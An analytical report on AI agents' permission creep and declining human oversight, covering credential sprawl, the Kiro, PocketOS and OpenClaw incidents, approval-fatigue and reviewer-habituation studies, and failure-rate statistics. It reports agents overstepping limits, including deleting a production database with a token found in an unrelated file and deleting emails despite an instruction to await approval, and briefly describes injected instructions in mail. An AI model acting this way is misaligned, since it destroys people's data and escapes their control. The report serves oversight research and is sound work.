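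Users usually create a "don't ask again" rule because repeated prompts irritate them. After reviewing one action, they set a rule for many future ones. According to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), such rules in Claude Code can allow particular commands, file paths and web domains, among other things, forbid them, or require the agent to ask first.

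Suppose a developer lets a coding agent run the project's test script without asking for approval each time. The agent can also edit files, including that script. The developer approved the script as it was then, but the rule also covers every later version. Companies can manage such rules centrally. Where they don't, *Pincer* describes the usual arrangement as a policy file that the user maintains, so the user who caused the permission creep is also responsible for noticing it.

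### Borrowed and forgotten credentials

Teams often run an agent under an employee's account because creating a separate one takes time. An auditor then finds the employee's name on the access list and asks whether she needs the access, which she may even if the agent doesn't.

An agent that runs under an employee's account also gains authority whenever the employee does. If the shop's support manager runs the agent under her own account and then takes charge of payroll, the agent can read the payroll too, although nobody has changed the agent. Microsoft says that teams consistently fail to establish whether an agent acts under its own identity, a user's or a mixture. After an incident, investigators may then be unable to tell who authorised the action.

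Shared agents create the opposite problem, since people can use the agent's access in place of their own. In an article for The Hacker News, the security vendor Wing Security gives the example of a marketing agent with broad access to customer data. A new employee with deliberately limited permissions asks it why customers are leaving, and it returns details about individual customers that he couldn't have opened himself. The example is hypothetical and the vendor sells a product for this problem, but it shows how each new group of users can reach more through the agent than their own permissions allow, even if the agent's permissions stay fixed.

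Agents also keep permissions they no longer need, because no event marks the last time a permission is needed and prompts a review. *CreepScope* replayed 12 scripted workflows and added up the leftover permissions at every step. The total averaged 13 whether the agent got permissions as it needed them, got all the task's permissions at the start, or had full access. Full access added another 91 for permissions the task never required.

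In August 2025, attackers stole the access tokens that connected Drift, a marketing service with an AI chat agent, to its customers' other systems. They used the tokens to reach the data of more than 700 organisations. Kolhe (2026), who works on agent security at Okta, a seller of access-management software, argues in *AI Security* that the main weakness was the tokens' long life, since many were months old and the connected services treated their use as normal traffic. The tokens' age doesn't show that they had outlived their purpose, because a customer who still used the chat agent needed a working token. Tokens that expired quickly would have limited the damage whether or not the stolen ones were still needed.

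### Growth with an unchanged permission list

After a successful trial, a team often moves an agent from test data to real data. The team may change only the address of the mailbox or database and keep the same tools and role name. The permission "read and delete mail" looks the same on an access list whether the mailbox holds fifty sample messages or ten years of correspondence. This one change can raise the stakes more than adding several new permissions.

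A more capable model can also expand what an agent can do, even if its permissions stay the same. In January, the shop's reviewer assessed the agent, including what it was likely to manage with its tools. A later model might combine those tools in ways the first one couldn't, or find a password that had been in a readable file all along. The supplier might upgrade the model without the shop requesting any new access.

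This route is supported more by reasoning than by recorded cases, and a better model may also make fewer mistakes. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* argues that withholding a credential protects a system however well the agent reasons, because nobody can misuse a credential that isn't there. So if a system is protected only because the agent can't use a credential it holds, that protection seems to last only until the next upgrade.

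### Ten grants make 45 pairs

New connectors, which link an agent to another service, often pass review because each is harmless on its own. Suppose the shop's agent can read customer records, and in July the manager also lets it email outside addresses so that it can contact couriers. The agent couldn't leak the records with only one of these permissions, but with both it can send the customer list to a stranger.

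An agent could use access it doesn't need by mistake, or because someone asked it to. If the agent also reads incoming mail, an outsider can send it instructions, which it may follow. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) makes the related point that broad grants help an agent finish its task but leave it with unneeded access that such injected instructions can exploit.

The number of combinations grows faster than the number of grants. With *n* grants there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten grants make 45 pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more. A reviewer who checks only the eleventh grant skips those ten pairs. If each check takes ten minutes, about as long as each of the furniture shop's decisions, reviewing ten grants singly takes an hour and 40 minutes, and reviewing the pairs takes another seven and a half hours. Ten grants also make 120 groups of three, and the planted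 message works only if the agent has three grants: reading incoming mail, reading the records and sending email.

Most of the 45 pairs will be harmless. The risk of a leak depends on how many pairs combine access to private data with a way to send it outside the company. If three of the ten grants read private data and two send information out, there are six such pairs. A third way to send information out would add three more, even if it works just like the two the company already approved. The risk a new grant adds therefore depends on the grants the agent already has, and a form that describes only the new connector won't list those.

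*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes two problems that would remain even if someone checked every pair. An agent may be unable to open sensitive data but able to approve another account's access to it. It may also be able to influence other agents. If the shop's support agent can send requests to a finance agent that pays invoices, it may be able to cause a payment even though none of its own permissions cover payments.

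### Why removal lags behind granting

A missing permission stops work at once. The agent returns an error, someone complains the same day, and whoever fixes it can confirm within minutes that the fix worked. But an unused permission causes no visible trouble. Shen notes in *Automatic Methods to Enhance Server Systems in Access Control Diagnosis* that mistakes in access settings may go unnoticed until a security incident.

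Large amounts of unused access can build up. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a site for storing and developing software, had more access than they needed. Neither figure is specific to AI agents, but companies often connect agents to systems that have accumulated unused permissions.

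The administrator also has more to lose than to gain by removing a permission. No one notices if he removes one that nobody needs, but if the agent needs it for the annual stock count, the count fails in December and he gets the blame. Leaving the permission in place does him no harm unless there is an incident, which may come years later, when someone else has his job.

Safely removing an agent's permission takes more information than granting it. The person who grants it only has to know of one task that requires it, but whoever removes it has to know that no task does, and the people who remember why the agent got the permission may have left.

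Suppose an agent gets two new permissions a month and needs each for three months. After a year in which none are removed, it has 24 permissions but needs only six. Those 24 can be combined into 276 pairs, compared with 15 for the six it needs. No single month's grants would have looked excessive. An expiry date on each grant would reverse the incentives, because someone would have to act to keep the access rather than to remove it.

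### Kiro and the engineer's role

Amazon and some of its employees have given different accounts of the December 2025 outage, in which Kiro deleted and recreated a system it was supposed to repair. According to Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*, the employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. They also said the engineers hadn't needed the usual second approval. Futurism's *Internal Saboteur* quotes a senior employee who called two recent outages "small but entirely foreseeable", because engineers had let an agent resolve a problem without intervening.

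Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the outage affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had enquired about it. A spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. These statements don't establish whether the engineer had turned off the default or had approved the deletion.

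The two sides also disagree about the second outage. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected its cloud business "entirely false". The Decoder reports a narrower denial from Amazon, that the second incident didn't affect a "customer facing AWS service", so the dispute may partly be about which disruptions count. Views within Amazon about AI's role in its outages may also have differed. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal document for an operations meeting first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

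The two accounts of the December outage are more compatible than they sound. In both, an engineer had too much access and the agent acted through it. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the system by hand. But the employees' account explains why the usual second approval didn't prevent the deletion. Amazon's response supports that account somewhat, since the company afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

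There isn't enough evidence to call this permission creep. Kiro got the engineer's authority in one step, when the engineer assigned it the bug, so its access was too broad from the start of the task. The engineer's role may have accumulated permissions over several years, or someone may have misconfigured it once. Amazon's phrase "broader permissions than expected" fits either explanation.

### The PocketOS token

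PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and vehicles. The cloud company Railway hosted its live database, which the agent deleted on 24 April 2026. PocketOS's founder, Crane, explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a credential problem, searched for another credential and found the domain-management token in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token himself, but writes that he didn't know it could also delete data. He was using Claude Opus 4.6, which he calls the most capable model in the industry, so the error can't simply be blamed on using a less capable model.

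Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the token had access to everything in the customer's account, the widest scope Railway offers. Narrower tokens existed, but he concedes that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious and led to "more access than the work required". Railway's website delayed deletions by 48 hours so customers could undo them, but the agent sent its command through an older programming interface, which deleted the data immediately.

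Crane complained that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful, while Abdelwahab listed four levels of access. The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, tried creating tokens and found a handful of scopes, which depended on where in the product the user created the token. None of the scopes limited a token to particular operations. A narrower token could therefore have kept the agent out of other projects, but Crane seems to be right that he couldn't have created one that could only manage domains.

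The damage was smaller than it first appeared, because Railway recovered the data, according to a later message from Crane quoted by Tom's Hardware. When Crane wrote his post, about 30 hours after the deletion, he had only a three-month-old backup, and his customers were rebuilding their bookings from payment records and emails. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to the older interface as well.

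The token was too broad from the day Crane created it, so its scope is not an example of creep. The agent gained the token's authority as soon as it could read the file containing the token, but the public accounts don't establish whether the token or the agent came first. If the agent was already there, its authority grew when someone saved the file, and an access list for the agent would not have shown the change.

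### The alignment director's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage email, to suggest messages to archive or delete. She had first trusted it with a less important inbox. When she asked it to check her real inbox too, it began deleting messages, although she had told it not to act until she approved. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her explanation: "Got overconfident because this workflow had been working on my toy inbox for weeks."

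Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. By then it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails, according to Wang and colleagues. People exaggerated the story as they retold it. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a technology conference speaker who said that the agent had deleted "her entire inbox".

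Yue thinks the size of the real inbox caused the failure. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session reaches the limit, the software replaces earlier text with a shorter version, a process called compaction. In her account, this removed her instruction to wait for approval. She had also deleted the instructions she found that told the agent to be proactive, but wasn't sure she had found them all. Her explanation is plausible, but it comes from her own posts, not from an independent investigation.

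This is the only one of the three cases in which the agent's authority clearly grew after a period of success. It is a very small example of permission creep, because Yue extended the agent's authority in one step and creep usually involves several grants. It also shows how a safeguard can stop working when an agent moves to real data. Her only protection against unwanted deletions was a sentence in the agent's instructions, which had been enough on the toy inbox. If she is right about compaction, more weeks with the toy inbox wouldn't have revealed the problem, because that inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

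## Do people grant more and check less as they use agents longer?

Summer Yue moved her agent from a toy inbox to her real one after it had worked well for some weeks, and usage data suggest that many other people similarly give agents more freedom over time. In Claude Code, experienced users let the agent act without approval about twice as often as new users do. They also interrupt it more often, so it is less clear whether they supervise it less.

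### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares Claude Code users by number of past sessions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 did so in more than 40%. The increase was gradual, which Anthropic takes as a sign that trust accumulates. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

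One possible explanation is that supervision is eroding. People stop checking actions in advance because nothing has gone wrong, and they interrupt more because an unchecked agent gets further down a wrong path before they notice. Anthropic prefers a more favorable explanation, that new users approve every step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users watch the work and step in when it needs redirecting. If Anthropic is right, supervision has changed form and may have improved, since intervening at the few moments that matter could prevent more harm than clicking "yes" two hundred times.

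The interruption rate can't settle whether people check less as they gain experience, because turning off permission prompts would raise it even if they checked just as much. A user who dislikes the next step can refuse it at a prompt, but has to interrupt the agent once prompts are off. Suppose each turn brings two prompts and the user refuses 3% of them, the average Anthropic reported in August. He then refuses something in about 6% of turns. If he turns the prompts off, four extra interruptions per hundred turns don't fully replace those refusals. With only one prompt per turn, he would have refused something in 3% of turns, and four extra interruptions more than replace those refusals. The February study reports interruptions by experience level but not refusals, so outsiders can't make this comparison with real data.

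Users interrupt agents only partly for safety reasons. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 14%, the user had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Some of the corrections may have stopped something harmful, but most of this looks like ordinary steering.

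Interrupting an agent also works only if someone is watching and the agent is slow enough to stop in time. In 60 of the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, the failure was visible but nobody had a real chance to stop it, and in 54 of those 60 the agent was working with high autonomy. One of the 60 was the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

The rise in auto-approval may partly reflect who the experienced users are. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred auto-approve from the start. Anthropic also cautions that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings at that time pushed new users towards approving each action.

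Some of Anthropic's internal data support the view that people are learning when to leave the agent alone. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions per session fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3. If the staff had merely become careless, their results should not have improved so much. But the models and the product also improved during those months, Claude judged which tasks succeeded, and an agent can complete a task after taking a risk that nobody noticed.

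The longest stretches of unattended work also grew. The median turn lasts around 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic suggests that users' growing trust and ambition contributed, because the rise was smooth across model releases. A jump at each release would have pointed to better models as the cause. The 99.9th percentile fell somewhat after mid-January, when the number of users was doubling.

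The study has less evidence about other kinds of agent. Claude rated 998,481 individual tool calls from companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models. It found some human involvement in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. The real rates are probably lower, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. It judged 0.8% of all the calls, or about 8,000, irreversible. These figures are snapshots, so they can't show whether any one company was checking less over time.

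In the study, 12% of the stops that Claude Code initiated were to request missing credentials, tokens or access. Each one left a user, like the furniture shop's administrator, with a blocked task and a quick way to unblock it. The study doesn't record what access the users then granted or whether they later revoked it.

### What users leave in their settings

Settings files come closer to recording permissions than counts of auto-approved sessions do, because a saved rule lasts until someone removes it. Anthropic's figures on these files, published in August 2026, show that 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule letting Claude Code run certain shell commands without asking as of June. (The shell is a text interface through which a program can start other programs and move or delete files.) The share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

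Most of these rules are broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% cover an interpreter such as Python, which it considers essentially equivalent. An agent that may run any Python program can use one to delete a folder, even if the user never allowed the delete command. If both percentages refer to all active users, as their sum suggests, then nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one with almost no practical limit.

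The growth in the share is better evidence that rules accumulate than that people were becoming more trusting. Since rules stay in place, the share of users with at least one would tend to rise even if nobody's attitude changed. Accumulation also matters more for permission creep than trust does.

According to the same post, 62% of users have at some point bypassed permissions altogether or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Comparing these figures with February's 20% and 40% wouldn't show a trend, because the February figures measure auto-approval by experience level.

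Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they read plans more closely. But competent people may disagree about how to do a piece of work, so users would reject more plans than routine commands even if they read both carefully. Testing whether users read the prompts requires showing them a bad command and seeing whether they approve it.

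Future usage figures may be less informative about users' habits. Anthropic announced in a 22 October update that auto mode, in which an automated check, rather than the user, reviews actions, would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. After that, a rise in actions taken without asking the user would reflect Anthropic's choice of default as well as users' trust.

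### The dangerous command

For the same announcement, Anthropic paid for an experiment of the kind just described. A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

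Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated check, which blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports the number of cases where the testers and the check disagreed, and subtraction gives the number where they agreed.

| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
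| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the two would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the automated check did alone. Both would have missed another 110, about one in ten.

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's refusal rate stayed flat. This is the most direct evidence that repeated approval reduces attention. Limiting everyone to short sessions would still solve little, because even fresh testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

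The drop from 17% to 5% could have another cause. Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned the position of the planted prompt at random. If the late planted prompts went mainly to people who had rushed through fifty other prompts, those people may have been less careful from the start.

The artificial setting could have distorted the results in either direction. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and a person in a test environment may reasonably assume that a command can't hurt anyone. They also didn't know the project as well as a developer knows her own, which made odd commands harder to notice. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. Developers protecting their own work would probably refuse more than 13.6%, but we can't tell from the experiment how much more.

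Anthropic also stands to gain from the comparison. The post announces a new default that lets Anthropic's models run longer without a person, and it advertises that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). The outside vendor recorded the testers' answers, which is some protection. A more serious problem is that the post omits how many harmless commands the automated check blocked in the experiment, since a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, reported at least one block in about 10% of its sessions, but there is no figure for how many of those blocks were correct.

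To address the objection about artificiality, the post includes data from real sessions in May and June 2026. Anthropic took sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data, and had a model grade the harm in each from 0 to 10. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because they were working on live systems, where mistakes are more severe. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flag, so they don't measure the chance of harm in an ordinary session.

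Anthropic still advises customers to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This is slightly at odds with an experiment in which people missed most of the danger. The advice makes sense if people pay more attention to a rare prompt about a live database than to the eightieth prompt of the afternoon. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

### Four hundred reviewers over several months

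Permission creep takes months, much longer than a session, which lasts hours. The closest evidence on that timescale is about people who review code written by agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used public GitHub records to follow 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents, for 11,429 reviews in all. Some of these reviewers appear in the data for up to 178 days.

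The researchers split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews asking for changes fell by half over roughly the same span. When they split each person's reviews into ten equal groups, in order, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first group to 42.4% in the last. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The approval rate rose for 52% of the reviewers, fell for 28%, and stayed the same for the rest.

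Approval of the agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% in January 2025 to 41.7% in July. To check whether people had become more lenient about all code, the researchers collected reviews of human-written pull requests in the same projects and found that approval fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. The agents' pull requests hadn't become smaller either.

Reviewers came to treat agents' code more favourably, but it is unclear whether the code had improved enough to justify this. Yu, Jia and colleagues think habit explains more of the change than good judgement does. Their main argument is that the reviewers who approved more also commented less, whereas a reviewer who had rationally gained trust would approve more and inspect just as closely. But reviewers write comments mostly when they find something wrong, so better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. All the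 agents received updates during 2025, and the researchers concede that they have no direct measure of code quality.

They also found that the median review came 13.5 hours after the pull request in the later half, compared with 3.9 hours in the earlier half. They suggest that pull requests spent longer in a queue and less time under active inspection. The data contain only submission times, so the claim about less active inspection is a guess.

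Even at the end, these reviewers approved fewer than half of the agents' pull requests in a review, far below the 97% for permission prompts. A pull request is finished work, usually with a description, and arrives when the reviewer has sat down to review, whereas a permission prompt interrupts other work. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of how software practitioners decide on such requests, adds that the agent may choose its commands as the task unfolds. The study also cites eye-tracking research in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but didn't review it more thoroughly overall, so time spent on a review is a poor measure of its quality.

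### Why people stop looking

Psychologists found the decline within a session long before coding agents existed. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour. This decline, called the vigilance decrement, appears in many tasks where a person waits for a rare signal. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, cites research showing that people also pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it.

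Automation complacency is a separate effect, in which people monitor a machine poorly because it has been reliable. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested it in 1993 with a simulated flight task. Participants steered and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and occasionally failed. They caught far fewer failures when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When their only task was to watch the gauges, they caught failures well in both conditions. This complacency therefore depends on having other work that seems a better use of attention, as a developer in the middle of a project does.

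The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that the person who has to take over when automation fails gets little practice in the skills needed, because failures are rare. Wang and colleagues think this problem has now reached ordinary users. One of their cases is a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months and posted videos praising it. On his last trip, Autopilot was on for 37 of 41 minutes, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. The car drove under a lorry crossing the road.

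A Drexel University professor argues, according to Inc. Russia, that AI may work reliably for months, so an employee gets used to checks rarely changing anything. When the system then makes an error, the employer holds that employee responsible.

Workload can produce the same behaviour in people who aren't complacent. The same article describes an internal study at Anthropic, in which agents' combined working hours passed the staff's in March and were six times the staff's by August. The study estimates that even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read what her agents produce. It also found that agents spend 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person to reply. In an office like that, every approval step visibly adds to the time agents sit idle.

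This makes it difficult to tell complacency from sensibly saving effort. Someone who has approved a thousand harmless commands would waste time reading the next one as carefully as the first, but they should still check the few commands that could do real damage. In the tester experiment, the testers approved a planted command that was clearly dangerous, so they were saving effort on all the prompts alike. The experiment can't show whether they would have done the same with their own database at stake.

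### Experts who go along with the agent

An experiment from October 2026 suggests that the agent may settle the decision even when a person reads the request, understands it and thinks about it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 analysts with experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect, to analyse data on an invented advice programme for farms. Each analyst used Claude Code and recommended whether to expand the programme or end it.

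The analysts had to make four choices on which experts could reasonably differ, such as how to measure a farm's productivity. For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this. The agent argued honestly for its assigned option and, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, was to change its position if the evidence went against it.

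On the four analytical choices, the analysts went with the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Analysts who had stated a preference before the agent gave its view switched in 60% of cases if the agent disagreed and 6% if it agreed.

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the programme to all the farms, 54% of the analysts recommended that, compared with 36% when it favoured something else, and a difference of that size could be chance (p = 0.069). But the agent's leanings on the earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the decisions to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it needs confirmation. If it holds up, four small choices, each reasonable, largely determined a conclusion that the analysts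 regarded as their own, much as small permissions add up in permission creep.

Most of this was missing from the analysts' own accounts. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more theirs than the agent's. If a manager approved a new permission because of the agent's explanation, the written justification might do little more than repeat it.

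The 86% is not an error rate, because both options were defensible every time, and an analyst who went along with the agent saved effort and lost nothing obvious. The trial also didn't measure change over time, since each person did only one task. Eleven other analysts chose to work without AI. Six of them made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent, and their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the agent users. The eleven were less experienced on average and had picked their own group, so the difference may not be due to the agent. Still, people working alone also make mistakes, which matters for any effort to reduce reliance on agents.

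All three researchers are at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, but this result, unlike the August post's, is inconvenient for a company that sells agents. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) presents it as a problem for the usual assumption that the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

### Counting incidents

If people grant agents more permissions and check them less, failures should follow in some deployments. Wang and colleagues compiled the broadest collection of such failures, a set of 695 incidents, and what we can conclude from its numbers depends on how they built it.

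They searched two public repositories of AI incidents, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They looked for the names of 98 agent products, incidents the repositories had tagged as agentic, and titles containing the words "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They checked each one against its news reports and dropped 255 because the system wasn't an agent, nothing had gone wrong, or the harm hadn't arisen between the agent and the people around it. Their broad definition of an agent includes chatbots and voice assistants, so many of the cases have little to do with software that holds credentials.

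The researchers developed 12 types of failure from a first batch of 200 incidents and revised them over more than sixteen rounds. An incident can belong to several types. They also classed each incident as low autonomy, where the user takes part in every contribution the agent makes, or high autonomy, where the agent takes the lead and the user delegates, approves or observes. Two researchers independently coded 139 of the incidents and agreed closely, and almost perfectly on the level of autonomy. In total, 453 incidents were low autonomy and 242 were high autonomy.

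Overextension of delegated authority, the type closest to permission creep, has 44 incidents, 28 at high autonomy and 16 at low. These are 11.6% of the high-autonomy incidents and 3.5% of the low-autonomy ones, respectively. Because the percentages are shares of incidents, the difference doesn't mean that agents are three times as likely to overextend their authority when they run on their own.

The data don't support that conclusion, and Wang and colleagues explicitly decline to draw it. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many agents run at each level of autonomy, and nobody knows that number. The incident count is also unreliable because repositories include only publicly reported incidents, and an agent that deletes a company's database is more newsworthy than a chatbot that keeps an old permission. Repositories also miss cases in which a company finds that an agent has too much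 access and quietly fixes the problem.

The repositories also lack many publicly reported incidents. One had 20 incidents with "agent" in the title and the other had 16, but only six were in both. If each had drawn independently from the same pool, that overlap would imply about 53 such incidents in total, of which the two had found 30. The true number is probably higher, because both rely on the press and tend to miss the same obscure cases. The search also missed some relevant records that were in the repositories. Wang and colleagues checked a random 280 of the records left out and found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, about 230 more remain. None of the 23 required a new type of failure, so the list of types seems more reliable than the counts.

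Incident reports also make permission creep hard to study, because they rarely record what approvals an agent needed or how long it had been running, and almost never how its access had changed since launch. Wang and colleagues therefore couldn't code those things. Their category covers excessive authority whether it was granted all at once or built up gradually. Kiro, for example, is among the 44 even though it received the engineer's authority in one step.

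They identify uneventful operation as one of four ways a safeguard can fail, because people come to rely on systems that have worked for months. This matches the laboratory findings on complacency, but the collection includes no successful deployments for comparison.

### The study that seems to be missing

No published study seems to follow the same agent deployments over months and record what each agent could do, how closely people checked it and what went wrong. Existing sources each cover only part of this. The GitHub study follows individual people for up to six months, but it concerns code review and doesn't involve permissions. The tester experiment includes a known dangerous command but covers a single session. The incident collection records what went wrong but not the history of each deployment. Even the basic research has a gap, as *Let the Agent Do It?* reports finding no earlier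 study of how developers understand and decide on individual permission requests as they come up during work.

Nearly all the evidence also comes from software development, which accounted for almost half of the tool calls in Anthropic's February data. Customer service, sales and finance each made up a few per cent at most. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, and can often restore an earlier version if it doesn't. Anthropic expects people to loosen their supervision more slowly, or differently, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. That may hold for doctors and lawyers, but it is less obvious for the furniture shop, where checking a refund takes no special skill and the main reason to stop is that there are several hundred a day.

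Anthropic is better placed than most to fill this gap because it can link a Claude Code user's sessions over time. So far it has compared users with different amounts of experience and published totals for all users' settings. It hasn't shown whether the users whose permission rules became broader also stopped interrupting their agents, or whether those agents had gained access to more important files or systems.

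## What does a long run without incidents prove?

The manager of the furniture shop has no study of other companies' agents to rely on, but she has her own agent's record. If the agent has issued 1,000 refunds without a mistake, she can work out how high its error rate could still be. The calculation is short, but it rests on assumptions that often fail for agents.

### The rule of three

Suppose every refund has the same probability *p* of going wrong, and one refund's outcome has no effect on another's. A single refund goes well with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* refunds in a row go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 1%, a run of 1,000 clean refunds would happen about once in 23,000 attempts, so the manager can practically rule that rate out. If *p* were 0.1%, such a run would happen 37% of the time, so she can't rule that rate out.

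Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. The upper bound on the failure rate is then the value of *p* at which a clean run has only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. After 1,000 clean refunds, the upper bound on *p* is about 3/1,000, or 0.3%.

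In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons for any *n* above 30. They wanted doctors to remember it when they read a report of a zero complication rate, or when they haven't yet had a disaster with a procedure themselves. A surgeon with 50 trouble-free operations can't exclude a complication rate of nearly 6%.

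The 95% in "95% upper bound" means that if the agent's true error rate were 0.3% or higher, a run this clean would happen at most one time in 20. It is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.3%. Anyone who wants a probability for the rate itself has to start with some belief about it, as Bayesian statisticians do. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that people base decisions on both kinds of "confidence" even though the two have "radically different meanings".

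### The chance of another thousand

A Bayesian starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as results come in. The simplest choice is the uniform prior, which makes every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. Averaged over all those rates, the chance of *n* clean refunds is 1/(*n* + 1), and the chance of *n* + 1 clean refunds is 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), the chance that the next refund is clean after *n* clean ones. The chance that it fails is therefore 1/(*n* + 2), or about 0.1% after 1,000 clean refunds.

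But the manager probably cares about more than the next refund. The same division gives (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1) as the chance that the next *m* refunds are all clean. If *m* equals *n*, that chance is barely more than one half, so after 1,000 clean refunds, the odds of another 1,000 without a failure are about even.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports the same result for software that runs continuously. If an observer with no prior knowledge has seen the software run without failure for a period, whether a day or a decade, they should give 50:50 odds that it will run without failure for as long again.

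These figures depend on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way to express ignorance, puts the chance that the next refund fails at one in 2,002 instead of one in 1,002. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting results, and recommends using whatever information is available. The uniform prior also isn't very realistic here. Before the first refund, it implies that the agent will get half of them wrong, and nobody would launch an agent they expected to fail that often.

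### Refunds of $50 and $5,000

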